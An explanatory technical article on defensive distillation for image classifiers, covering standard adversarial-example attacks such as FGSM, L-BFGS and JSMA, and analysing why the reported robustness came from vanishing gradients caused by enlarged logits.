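# Defensive distillation and the attacks that defeated it

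## Background: how a classifier is attacked and what distillation is

Defensive distillation is a method of training neural-network classifiers so that small, deliberate changes to an input do not change the label the network assigns. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed it in November 2015 in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, and it stopped nearly all the attacks they tried. New attacks defeated it in the summer of 2016. Both the defense and these attacks depend on the last step of a classifier's computation, which converts scores into probabilities.

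### Scores, probabilities and the loss

An image classifier passes the pixel values of an image through a series of layers and ends with one score per class. These scores are the logits, z₁ to z_N for N classes, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to 1:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, which is 1 in ordinary classifiers. The network predicts the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the largest logit.

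Suppose a classifier of handwritten digits had only three classes, "2", "3" and "7", and gave one particular image of a 2 the logits 10, 5 and 0. With those logits fixed, the temperature alone decides how confident the output looks:

| Temperature | Probability of "2" | Probability of "3" | Probability of "7" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.0067 | 0.00005 |
| 20 | 0.419 | 0.326 | 0.254 |
| 100 | 0.350 | 0.333 | 0.317 |

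The ranking stays the same because dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change their order. As T grows, the probabilities get closer together and approach 1/N, which is one third here.

Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, to lower a loss. The usual loss for classifiers is the cross-entropy, C = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ, where p is the label written as a list of probabilities. An ordinary "hard" label puts 1 on the correct class and 0 on the rest, so the loss reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. For the image above at T = 1, the loss is about 0.007. If the correct label were "3", it would be about 5.

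The derivative of this loss with respect to each logit has a very simple form. Since log qᵢ = zᵢ/T − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T), and the label probabilities sum to 1, differentiating gives

∂C/∂zᵢ = (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T

which is the expression that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, use. At temperature 1 it is just probability minus label. For the image of the 2 with its correct label, the three derivatives are −0.0067, 0.0067 and 0.00005: the answer is already almost right and the loss barely pushes on the logits. With the label "3" they are 0.993, −0.993 and 0.00005, a strong push.

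In training, an algorithm called backpropagation carries these derivatives back through the layers to the weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and carries them all the way back to the pixels. By the chain rule, at T = 1,

∂C/∂x = Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ) · ∂zᵢ/∂x

so whatever the attacker learns from the loss has first gone through the factors qᵢ − pᵢ. If the softmax output is so close to 0 or 1 that these factors vanish, a state known as saturation, the loss on the correct label gives no direction in which to change the image.

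### Adversarial examples and how to measure them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, though a person would still recognize it. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) coined the term. The US standards agency NIST (2025) credits Szegedy's group and Biggio and colleagues with independently discovering in 2013 how to find such inputs by gradient optimization. It traces simpler attacks on spam filters back to 2004.

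A targeted attack must make the network assign an input to one chosen wrong class, for example by labeling a 2 as "7". An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, regard untargeted attacks as strictly weaker, because an attacker can run a targeted attack once for each wrong class and keep the result closest to the original input.

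A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture and weights and can therefore compute any derivative. Researchers usually justify assuming this much access by pointing to transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one network to fool another. An attacker without access can train a substitute network, attack it, and send the resulting examples to the real target. Szegedy and colleagues found early evidence of transfer on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. A network with layers of 100 units misclassified 20.3% of the examples made for a separately trained network with two hidden layers of 200 units. It made no errors on images with random noise of a larger average size.

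Defining "slightly altered" requires a measure of distortion, and the literature on images mostly uses three. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, L0 is the number of pixels that changed, L2 is the Euclidean length of the change (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes), and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. The measures can give different answers about which of two altered images is closer to the original. Raising 32 pixels of a digit from 0 to 1 gives an L0 distance of 32, an L2 distance of about 5.7 and an L∞ distance of 1. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.25 gives distances of 784, 7 and 0.25. None of the three matches human perception exactly, and each of the early attacks mainly used a different one.

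### The attacks available by early 2016

Szegedy and colleagues treated the search for an adversarial example as an optimization problem. Given an image x and a wrong label l, the attacker wants the smallest change r, by L2 length, such that the classifier labels x + r as l and every pixel of x + r stays between 0 and 1. The limits on the pixels form the "box" in the method's name, box-constrained L-BFGS. The condition on the label is harder to handle, since a label either flips or does not and offers no slope to follow. They replaced it with the loss on the target label:

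minimize c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), with every pixel of x + r in [0, 1]

L-BFGS is a general-purpose optimizer that uses recent gradients to estimate how a function curves. Each run solves the problem for one fixed value of c, the weight on distance. A larger c keeps the image closer to the original but makes the label less likely to change. The attacker therefore repeats the optimization for many values of c and keeps the closest image that changes the label.

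The method found a close adversarial example for every image on every network tested. On one small digit classifier, a root-mean-square change of 0.058 per pixel, on average, reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. So the small changes that fool the classifier lie in particular directions that random sampling almost never hits.

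The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, gives up closeness for speed. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, compute the gradient of the loss once and move every pixel by the same amount ε, up or down according to the gradient's sign:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the training loss, θ is the weights and y is the correct label. The step makes the correct label less likely, so the attack is untargeted. The targeted version uses the loss on the target label and a minus sign, because the attacker wants that loss to fall. The sign function discards the gradient's size, so a tiny gradient works as well as a large one, as long as it is not exactly zero.

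A single step can be enough because images have many pixels. If a score is a weighted sum of n pixels, with weights of average magnitude m, moving every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn. The L∞ distortion stays at ε however large the image is, but the effect on the score grows with the number of pixels. For a digit of 784 pixels and ε = 0.25, it is 196m. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for this to happen in them too, against the earlier suspicion that extreme nonlinearity was the cause. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a classifier with no hidden layers misclassified 99.9% of the altered test images. A maxout network, a deeper type made of piecewise linear units, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

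The Jacobian-based saliency map attack, JSMA, goes the other way and changes few pixels by a lot. It comes from the group that proposed defensive distillation in the same month: Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, compute the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every class output with respect to every pixel, and use it to rank pixels. A pixel is useful if brightening it raises the output for the target class t and lowers the sum of the outputs for all the others. Few single pixels pass both tests, so the attack scores pairs. For pixels a and b, with F standing for the class outputs,

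α = ∂Fₜ/∂xₐ + ∂Fₜ/∂x_b

β = Σ_{j≠t} (∂Fⱼ/∂xₐ + ∂Fⱼ/∂x_b)

and the attack picks the pair with the largest −αβ among those with α > 0 and β < 0. Their own example shows what pairing gains. One pixel has a target derivative of 5 but a sum of 0.1 for the other classes; a second has −0.5 and −6. Each fails one test alone. Together they give α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, and the pair qualifies.

The algorithm sets both pixels to full brightness, removes them from the pool, recomputes the Jacobian and repeats until the network outputs the target class or the number of altered pixels reaches a cap. With the cap at 14.5% of the image, it succeeded in 97.10% of 270,000 attempts on MNIST. Successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 out of 784. Each attempt took less than a second. An online study gave some support for the cap. People still classified about 90% of the digits correctly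 when the attack had altered less than 14.29% of the pixels, compared with 95.3% for untouched digits.

In their implementation, Papernot and colleagues took the derivatives of the logits rather than the probabilities, although their formulas refer to the network's output. They explained that the softmax produces extreme derivative values that make the saliency map less accurate.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), also published in November 2015, added an untargeted attack for L2 distance. The attack treats the network as linear around the current image, moves to the nearest class boundary of that linear approximation, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. The paper's comparison of attacks shows the tradeoff between speed and precision. It measures distortion as the L2 length of the change divided by the L2 length of the image, averaged over the test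 set. For FGSM, it uses the smallest ε that fooled the network on 90% of the images.

| Attack | Distortion, digit network | Time per image | Distortion, CIFAR-10 network | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.0 | 20 ms | 0.12 | 180 ms |
| L-BFGS | 0.25 | over 4 s | 0.024 | over 50 s |
| DeepFool | 0.20 | 110 ms | 0.023 | 1,100 ms |

(CIFAR-10 is a collection of small color photographs in ten classes; the two networks are LeNet and Network in Network, both standard designs of the time.)

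On the digit network, the estimated distance to the nearest adversarial example was five times larger with FGSM than with DeepFool. For this reason, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warned that imprecise attacks can lead to wrong conclusions about robustness. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists within a certain distance, but a failed attack doesn't prove that none exists, since a better search might have found one.

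### Ordinary knowledge distillation

Distillation began as a way to make models smaller. A large network, or an ensemble of networks whose predictions are averaged, is often more accurate than a small network but needs too much computation to serve many users. Hinton and colleagues transfer what the large model has learned by training the small one on the large model's output probabilities, known as soft labels.

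Soft labels carry information that hard labels lack. A large network might give one handwritten 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and reverse those probabilities for another 2. The ratios show whether each 2 looks more like a 3 or a 7. At temperature 1, these probabilities are too close to zero to affect the cross-entropy much. Raising the temperature makes them large enough to matter, as in the three-class table above, where the probability of "3" rises from under 1% to about a third.

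Once the large network is trained, its softmax output at a high temperature becomes the soft label for each training image. The small network trains on these labels with its own softmax at the same high temperature, and after training its temperature is set back to 1. Adding a second loss term on the correct hard labels, at temperature 1 and with a lower weight, usually helps. Because the gradients from the soft labels shrink roughly as 1/T², Hinton and colleagues multiply them by T² to keep the two terms in balance.

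They credit Rich Caruana and collaborators with an earlier version, in which the small model learned to reproduce the large model's logits. This is a limiting case of distillation. When T is large compared with the logits, and both sets of logits have mean zero, the gradient is approximately (zᵢ − vᵢ)/(NT²), where vᵢ are the large network's logits. Training then pulls each of the small network's logits toward the corresponding logit in the large one.

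On MNIST, a large network with two hidden layers of 1,200 units made 67 errors on the 10,000 test images, and a smaller one with two layers of 800 units made 146. When the small network was also trained to match the large one's soft labels at T = 20, it made 74. In another experiment, the small network's training data contained no 3s, so it could learn about them only from the soft labels of other digits. It still classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly after a single parameter, its bias against the class "3", was corrected.

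AI companies still routinely distill their own large language models into cheaper versions, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The small model typically trains on text that the large one generated, as Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues describe in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026). Some recent defenses, such as those Jiang tested in *DistillGuard* (2026), alter or withhold a model's outputs to stop outsiders from distilling it. Defensive distillation is unrelated to these defenses.

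For their 2015 defense, Papernot and colleagues kept distillation's soft labels and high temperature but gave both networks the same architecture, because they wanted resistance to attack rather than a smaller model.

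## The defense proposed in November 2015 and the results reported for it

### The design goal

Papernot and colleagues based the defense on a general description of attacks, in which every known method alternates between estimating how strongly each input feature affects the network's output and choosing which features to change. (A feature is a single input number, so a gray pixel is one feature and a color pixel is three.) FGSM makes the estimate with the gradient of the loss, and the JSMA uses the Jacobian. Both rely on derivatives, and large derivatives help the attacker because a small change to the input then makes a large difference to the output. Papernot and colleagues concluded that a defense should shrink the derivatives around each image, which they described as smoothing the network.

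They also defined the quantity they wanted to increase. For an image x, Δ(x) is the size of the smallest change that makes the network assign a different label. The robustness of a network F is the average of Δ(x) over the kind of images it has to classify:

ρ(F) = E[Δ(x)], where Δ(x) = min { ‖r‖ : label(x + r) ≠ label(x) }

Robustness is the average radius of the largest ball around each image within which the network's label stays the same. Derivatives, which don't appear in this definition, describe how the output changes very close to an image. A network can have tiny derivatives at an image and still change its label a short distance away.

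They thought a practical defense should leave the architecture nearly unchanged, preserve accuracy, not slow down classification, and work for altered images reasonably close to the training data. They ruled out weight decay, a standard way of keeping a network's weights small, because they expected it to hurt accuracy. They also ruled out double backpropagation, an older training method that penalizes large input gradients. It slows training, and they objected that it limits sensitivity only to infinitesimal changes, very near the training examples. This last objection is fair, and it is relevant to any defense that works by shrinking derivatives.

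The defense was designed to stop an attacker who has access to the trained network, or a good copy of it, and wants the network to output one particular wrong class.

### The procedure

Defensive distillation takes a training set with ordinary hard labels, an architecture that ends in a softmax, and a temperature T above 1.

1. Train a first network on the images and their hard labels, with the softmax at temperature T.
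2. Run this network on every training image, still at temperature T, and record the probabilities it gives. These are the soft labels.
3. Train a second network with the same architecture on the same images, using the soft labels and again a softmax at temperature T. This is the distilled network.
4. Set the temperature of the distilled network to 1 and use it to classify new images. The first network has no further use.

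The steps closely follow those of Hinton and colleagues, with two main differences. The two networks are the same size, and step 3 omits the additional loss term on the hard labels, so the distilled network learns only from the soft labels.

If a training image shows a badly written 7 that resembles a 1, the first network might assign probabilities of 0.6 to "7" and 0.4 to "1". The distilled network then learns to reproduce those probabilities.

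The defense requires one extra training run and adds no computation afterward. The finished network has the same layers and softmax as an undistilled one but different weights. Resetting the temperature doesn't affect accuracy, because the ranking of the classes stays the same. It does change the probabilities, and therefore any derivatives of them that an attacker might compute. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) explains that the temperature is reset to make predictions more confident. At a high temperature, the output would stay close to 1/N for every class.

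### Three arguments for the defense

The 2015 paper presents its theory as a first step toward an explanation, not a definitive proof. When Papernot and colleagues presented the work at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy on May 24, 2016, their slide explained the intuition under two headings, one about constraining training and one about reducing the Jacobian. The paper also makes an argument from learning theory.

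Papernot and colleagues considered hard labels a source of overconfidence. A hard label trains the network to push the correct class's probability toward 1 and all the others toward 0, whatever the image looks like. An 8 often contains strokes typical of a 3, for example, and a hard label trains the network to ignore the resemblance. With a soft label, every class contributes a term to the loss, and training constrains each output in proportion to how likely that class is. They expected the resulting network to fit individual training images less tightly and to behave better on inputs near them.

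The same difference appears in the derivative of the loss with respect to a logit, (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T, which is zero for every logit only when the output matches the label. Finite logits can match a soft label, but they can't match a hard label, because that requires a probability of exactly 1 for the correct class. Training on hard labels can therefore always lower the loss by pushing the logits further apart.

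They noticed a problem with this themselves. The cross-entropy between the soft labels and the distilled network's output splits into two parts:

cross-entropy = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The distilled network's training loss is the sum of H(p), the entropy of the soft labels, which the network can't influence, and KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the output q is from the soft label p and is zero only when they are equal. Perfect training would therefore reproduce the first network's outputs on the training images, and the theory gives no reason why a copy should resist attacks better than the original. "Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks" responds that real training never reaches this point, because the optimization problem is not convex and the data are finite, and that the distilled network did behave better in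 experiments. This leaves the contribution of the second training run unexplained. Attacking the first network with its temperature reset to 1 would have tested that contribution directly, but the baseline was a network trained in the ordinary way.

The argument about the Jacobian is more mathematical. Each probability depends on a pixel xⱼ through all the logits. Applying the quotient rule to the softmax gives

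∂qᵢ/∂xⱼ = (1/T) · exp(zᵢ/T)/g² · Σₗ (∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂zₗ/∂xⱼ) · exp(zₗ/T), where g = Σₗ exp(zₗ/T)

Since exp(zᵢ/T)/g is just qᵢ, this is the same as

∂qᵢ/∂xⱼ = (qᵢ/T) · (∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − Σₗ qₗ · ∂zₗ/∂xⱼ)

Increasing a pixel's value raises the probability of a class if it raises that class's logit by more than it raises the probability-weighted average of all the logits. The effect on the probability is this difference multiplied by qᵢ/T.

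Papernot and colleagues concluded that, for fixed logits, raising T shrinks every entry of the Jacobian, both because of the factor 1/T in front and because the logits are divided by T before the exponential. At high temperatures the entries do shrink. For the classifier with logits 10, 5 and 0 for "2", "3" and "7", the derivative of q, the probability of "2", with respect to its own logit is q(1 − q)/T, which falls from 0.012 at T = 20 to 0.0023 at T = 100.

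In one version of the paper, Papernot and colleagues state the observation as a proposition that the smallest input change needed to shift the output probabilities by a given amount never gets smaller as T rises. In the limit it becomes infinite, because the network then gives each of the N classes probability 1/N for every image. They took this to explain why adversarial examples become harder to make. But the proposition is about probabilities, and if the logits are fixed, changing the temperature changes neither an image's label nor its distance to the nearest image with a different label.

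The derivation describes a softmax at temperature T, but step 4 resets the distilled network to temperature 1, where both reasons for small derivatives disappear from the formula. The authors argued that the reset should do no harm. It leaves the weights alone and only makes the probabilities more extreme without reordering the classes, so they thought the low sensitivity produced by training at a high temperature would remain in the weights. They called this an intuition, said their experiments agreed with it, and left the formal analysis to future work. The whole defense depends on this step, but the derivation can't support it because it holds the logits fixed, while training at temperature T changes them.

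The argument from learning theory uses a theorem by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues that gives two conditions for a learning method to generalize, meaning that its loss on new data approaches the best achievable loss. First, the method's average loss on its training set must approach the minimum as the set grows. Second, the method must be stable, so that replacing one training example changes the loss on any given example by at most an amount that also shrinks to zero as the set grows.

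Papernot and colleagues reasoned that a high temperature provides the stability. Training the first network on two datasets that differ in one example produces two almost identical sets of soft labels when T is high enough, so the distilled network gets nearly the same training signal in both cases. Distillation also minimizes the training loss, and the theorem then implies that the distilled network generalizes well.

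They conceded that this does not prove that a distilled network generalizes better than an undistilled one. Training a deep network is a non-convex problem with no guarantee of finding the minimum, and they knew of no good results on the learnability of such networks in general. Even a complete proof would not have covered all adversarial examples. The theorem defines generalization over new examples from the same distribution as the training data, and they noted that adversarial examples need not come from that distribution, because attackers construct them to break what the network has learned.

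### The attack experiments

Because the theory was so incomplete, the case for the defense rested mainly on experiments. These used two nine-layer networks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. Both have two convolutional layers, a pooling layer, two more convolutional layers, another pooling layer, two fully connected layers and a softmax layer. The CIFAR-10 network is wider, with 64 and then 128 filters in its convolutional layers and 256 units in each fully connected layer, compared with 32, 64 and 200 for the MNIST network. Each network was trained for 50 passes through the training set (epochs). Without distillation, the MNIST network classified 99.51% of the test images correctly and the CIFAR-10 network 80.95%.

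The group tested the defense with its own attack, the JSMA. For each network, they drew 100 images at random and tried to get each one classified as each of the nine wrong classes, for a total of 900 targeted attempts. An attempt failed if the attack had not reached its target class after changing 112 features. The group told Carlini and Wagner (2016), who report it in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, that this evaluation took the JSMA's derivatives from the probabilities instead of the logits used in the original attack.

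The limit of 112, or 14.29% of the 784 pixels, comes from the online study of altered digits in the earlier JSMA paper. Papernot and colleagues had found that people classified only 71% of the digits correctly above that level. The limit has no such basis for CIFAR-10, where each image has 3,072 features (32 by 32 pixels with three color values each) and 112 is 3.6% of them.

Papernot and colleagues repeated the attack on networks distilled at nine temperatures. The success rates were:

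| Training temperature | CIFAR-10, attack success | MNIST, attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Undistilled | 87.89% | 95.89% |
| 1 | 92.78% | 91% |
| 2 | 87.67% | 82.23% |
| 5 | 67% | 24.67% |
| 10 | 47.56% | 6.78% |
| 20 | 18.23% | 1.34% |
| 30 | 13.23% | 1.44% |
| 40 | 9.34% | 0.45% |
| 50 | 6.23% | 1.45% |
| 100 | 5.11% | 0.45% |

On MNIST, the attack went from almost always succeeding to almost never succeeding. Above T = 20, the differences in success rate are too small to mean much, because 0.45% of 900 attempts is four successes and 1.34% is twelve. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was still falling at T = 100.

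The networks in the T = 1 row went through the full procedure, including the second training run on another network's probabilities, but without a raised temperature. The attack succeeded about as often on them as on the undistilled networks, slightly less on MNIST and slightly more on CIFAR-10. So distillation by itself gave almost no protection, and the effect came from the temperature. This is consistent with the argument about soft labels, because labels produced at T = 1 are nearly hard. But the success rates aren't enough to determine whether the protection came from the information in the labels or from something else that a high temperature does to the network.

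Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The text gives the CIFAR-10 success rates as 89.9% without distillation and 16.76% at T = 20, but the table lists 87.89% and 18.23%. The text's list of tested temperatures omits T = 40, which is in the table. The text also has the rates leveling off at about 5% for MNIST and 0% for CIFAR-10, apparently with the two datasets swapped. The conclusion gives the CIFAR-10 rate as below 5%, although the lowest measured value was 5.11%. These discrepancies don't change the overall result, and the two pairs of CIFAR-10 numbers may come from separate runs.

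### Accuracy, gradients and confidence

Distillation had little effect on accuracy. At T = 20, the distilled MNIST network scored 99.05%, and the distilled CIFAR-10 network scored 81.39%, slightly better than its undistilled counterpart. Over all temperatures, accuracy fell by less than 1.28 percentage points on MNIST and by at most 1.37 on CIFAR-10. But MNIST is an easy task with few errors to begin with, so the drop from 99.51% to 99.05% nearly doubled the number of mistakes on the 10,000 test images, from 49 to 95. Carlini and Wagner also found a small drop, from 99.4% to 99.1%, when they rebuilt the MNIST network and distilled it at T = 100.

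Papernot and colleagues considered T = 20 a good compromise for the digit network and advised others using the defense to find their own value by experiment.

To test whether distillation reduces sensitivity, Papernot and colleagues compared the networks by the average size of the derivatives that the JSMA uses, computed for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

| Average derivative | Undistilled network | Distilled network, T = 100 |
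|---|---|---|
| Above 0.001 | 4,763 images | 172 images |
| Below 10⁻⁴⁰ | 8 images | 7,908 images |

They summarized the change as a reduction by a factor of more than 10³⁰ and read it as evidence that the distilled network is smoother around the images. A factor that large should have made them question this reading. If a derivative stayed at 10⁻⁴⁰, moving a pixel across its whole range would leave the output the same to dozens of decimal places. But the network still told ten kinds of object apart with about 80% accuracy, so its output had to change drastically somewhere between one image and another, and the derivatives at the test images can't show where. The derivatives are also near the limit of the 32-bit floating-point format used in the experiments, whose smallest positive value is about 10⁻⁴⁵.

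The paper also reports the network's average confidence over the CIFAR-10 test images, counting the highest probability for each correctly classified image and zero for each error. This measurement supports the same conclusion, although the paper presents it as a benefit.

| Training temperature | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 71.85% | 71.99% | 78.05% | 80.77% | 81.06% |

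The errors count as zero, so this average can't exceed the accuracy. At T = 20 the accuracy was 81.39%. Dividing 81.06 by 81.39 gives an average confidence of about 99.6% on the images that the network got right. At T = 1 the corresponding figure is roughly 89%, if the accuracy there was close to that of the undistilled network. Distillation at a high temperature had made the network almost completely certain of nearly every correct answer. This sits badly with the argument that soft labels protect a network by curbing its overconfidence. (On MNIST the test was uninformative, since confidence was near 99% at every temperature.)

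### The minimum-change measure

The remaining experiment tried to estimate the robustness ρ(F). Nobody can search all possible changes to an image, so Papernot and colleagues used the JSMA instead. For each of the 10,000 test images, they ran the attack toward all nine wrong classes and took the smallest number of features it changed. They then averaged these minimums.

On MNIST the average rose from 1.55% of the features without distillation (about 12 pixels) to 13.79% at T = 20 (about 108 pixels), which they reported as a 790% increase. Elsewhere the paper repeats the 790% figure but gives the final value as 14.08%, which would be an increase of 808%. On CIFAR-10 the average rose from 0.39% to 2.56% at T = 50, an increase of 556%, though another passage gives the final value as 2.57%.

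These figures are much weaker than direct evidence that adversarial examples had moved further away, because the measure depends on the attack. A successful attempt gives an upper bound on Δ(x), but a failed one gives no bound and still has to be included in the average somehow. In the earlier JSMA paper, Papernot and colleagues counted failures at the maximum distortion, which is why the average there was 4.44% over all attempts and 4.02% over the successful ones. How failures are counted hardly matters when there are few of them, but it matters a great deal for a distilled network, where nearly every attempt fails.

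The MNIST figures fit this explanation well. The attack stops at 112 pixels, so no image can contribute more than 14.29%, and the reported averages of 13.79% and 14.08% are just below that ceiling. At T = 100, the attack succeeded in 0.45% of attempts, so at most about 4% of the images had even one wrong class that it could reach. If the other 96% count as 14.29% each, the average must be between 13.7% and 14.29%, wherever the true nearest adversarial examples are. The measure therefore gives the same information as the success rate, and it rises when an attack fails for any reason, even one unrelated to distance.

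### Smoothed labels and untested attacks

In one experiment, Papernot and colleagues tested whether the soft labels need to come from a network. They trained the digit network with label smoothing, a simpler method that assigns 0.9 to the correct class and the same small value to every wrong class. They then attacked it with the same settings. The attack succeeded 86% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the distilled network.

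They attributed the difference to information about similarity between classes, which a network's probabilities contain and smoothed labels lack. That is possible, but defensive distillation, unlike label smoothing, also trains at one temperature and classifies at another. The 91% success rate at T = 1 suggests that the change of temperature matters more. The labels in that test came from a network, with whatever information about similar classes they contained at that temperature, and the attack still worked nearly as well as before.

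All the reported success rates come from one attack, with distortion measured as the number of changed features. Papernot et al. wrote that the defense might still be vulnerable to other attacks, such as L-BFGS, the fast gradient sign method and genetic algorithms, but thought distillation would probably help against these too. They left other distance measures, such as L2, to future work. Papernot and McDaniel later added results for the fast gradient sign method, in July 2016.

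They were more confident about attackers who might adapt, arguing that defensive distillation opens no new line of attack and so would not start an arms race with attackers. They reasoned that existing attacks are designed to be approximately optimal against any network, so even an attacker who knew about the distillation would have no clear way to exploit it.

Their own earlier work gives reason to doubt the premise. The JSMA paper describes its algorithm as a best-first heuristic search without backtracking, so the attack never reconsiders a pixel it has changed. The fast gradient sign method is fast but does not look for the closest adversarial example, and DeepFool had already found much closer ones. None of these attacks was guaranteed to find an adversarial example where one exists. An attacker who knew about the distillation would also know T, the number by which the softmax divided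 the logits in training but not in use.

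## Why the gradients vanished

The change in temperature between training and use explains the tiny derivatives, the near-total confidence and most of the failed attacks in the 2015 experiments. Carlini and Wagner published this explanation in July 2016, along with an attack based on it.

### Training at a high temperature enlarges the logits

During training, the softmax takes as input the logits z divided by the temperature T. For given labels, the loss depends only on z/T, so the best value of z/T is the same at every temperature. The logits must therefore be T times larger at temperature T than at temperature 1. An ordinary architecture can easily produce these larger logits, because its final layer computes them as weighted sums, and multiplying that layer's weights and biases by T multiplies every logit by T.

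An ordinary network might give an image of a 2 the logits 10, 5 and 0. A network trained at T = 20 needs the logits 200, 100 and 0 to give the same probabilities during training. When the temperature returns to 1, the softmax no longer divides these logits by 20.

Both training runs of defensive distillation enlarge the logits. The second network has to reproduce the first network's probabilities at temperature T, so its logits must be on the same enlarged scale.

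In *Temperature check*, Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues (2020) worked out how the logits grow early in training, while the network's output still depends almost linearly on its weights. From the same starting values, u = z/T changes at temperature T and learning rate η (the size of the training steps) exactly as it would at temperature 1 and learning rate η/T². One factor of 1/T comes from the derivative of the loss, (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T, and the other from the division by T in u. A high temperature therefore slows the growth of u, but doesn't change the path u follows in this early phase.

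They also trained a wide residual network, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with ordinary hard labels and a learning rate tuned to each temperature. At the end of training, u was about the same size at every temperature, so the logits had grown roughly in proportion to T. *Softmax Tempering for Training Neural Machine Translation Models* (2020) describes the same effect in translation systems. Training enlarges the logits, which offsets the temperature, so the probabilities are sharper than usual when the system runs without it.

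Carlini and Wagner measured how much the logits grew on digit networks, using the L1 norm (the sum of the logits' absolute values). The average norm was 83 times larger on the network distilled at T = 100 than on the undistilled network, at 482 (standard deviation 457) compared with 5.8 (standard deviation 6.4). Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, trained networks to tell two digits apart and found logits roughly 15 times larger at T = 30. Both factors are smaller than T, probably because networks learn more slowly at high temperatures and training may end before the logits reach their full size.

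### What the original argument left out

The 2015 derivation held the logits fixed, but training enlarges them. Substituting z = Tu into its formula for the Jacobian gives

∂qᵢ/∂xⱼ = (qᵢ/T) · (∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − Σₗ qₗ · ∂zₗ/∂xⱼ) = qᵢ · (∂uᵢ/∂xⱼ − Σₗ qₗ · ∂uₗ/∂xⱼ)

and T has disappeared. The result is the Jacobian of an ordinary network with logits u. If the logits grow in full proportion to T, the temperature doesn't smooth the network even during training, and the weights have no reduced sensitivity to preserve when the temperature returns to 1.

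In use, the probabilities become q′ = softmax(Tu), and their derivatives are

∂q′ᵢ/∂xⱼ = T · q′ᵢ · (∂uᵢ/∂xⱼ − Σₗ q′ₗ · ∂uₗ/∂xⱼ)

The factor T makes the derivatives larger, but the more extreme probabilities usually make them much smaller. With two classes and a gap of g between the values of u, the derivative of the top probability is T · q′(1 − q′) · ∂g/∂xⱼ. Away from the boundary between the classes, q′(1 − q′) is approximately exp(−Tg), which shrinks far faster than T grows. On the boundary, both probabilities are ½ and the derivative is T times that of the ordinary network. The output is therefore almost flat around most images and extremely steep where the label changes, which is how a network with derivatives below 10⁻⁴⁰ at most test images could still tell ten kinds of object apart.

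An ordinary network with logits u also gives the probabilities softmax(Tu) when run at temperature 1/T. A network distilled at T = 100 therefore behaves in use roughly like an ordinary network at a temperature of 0.01, whereas the 2015 analysis was about high temperatures.

One measurement in the 2015 paper seems to contradict this account. Papernot and colleagues reported that the CIFAR-10 network's average top probability was 0.72 at T = 1, 0.14 at T = 20 and 0.11 at T = 40, and used these figures to explain why the attack's success rate leveled off. If the logits had grown in proportion to T, the average would have stayed near 0.72. The paper doesn't specify whether each figure came from a separately trained network or all came from one network run at several temperatures. A single network seems more likely, because derivatives below 10⁻⁴⁰ imply logit gaps of around 90, which would give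 the top class a probability above 0.2 even at T = 100.

### When the numbers round to zero

The 32-bit format used in the 2015 experiments holds positive numbers at full precision only down to about 10⁻³⁸. Smaller numbers, called subnormals, have fewer and fewer significant digits down to the format's limit near 10⁻⁴⁵, and anything much smaller becomes zero. Just below 1, the format's steps are much larger, about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the top probability rounds to exactly 1 at a logit gap of about 17.

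For the image with logits 10, 5 and 0, the gap is 5. The table shows what happens to the probability of the runner-up, "3", when all the logits grow by the same factor:

| Logits multiplied by | Logit gap | Exact probability of "3" | In 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 4 | 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁹, but "2" rounds to 1 |
| 20 | 100 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | subnormal, with little precision left |
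| 100 | 500 | 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸ | 0 |

The runner-up's probability rounds to zero when the gap between the top two logits reaches about 104. If the logits grow in full proportion to T, an ordinary gap of 5.2 is enough to reach that point at T = 20, and a gap of only about 1 is enough at T = 100. Images near a decision boundary have smaller gaps and can keep usable derivatives. This fits the CIFAR-10 measurements at T = 100, where about a fifth of the images still had average derivatives above 10⁻⁴⁰.

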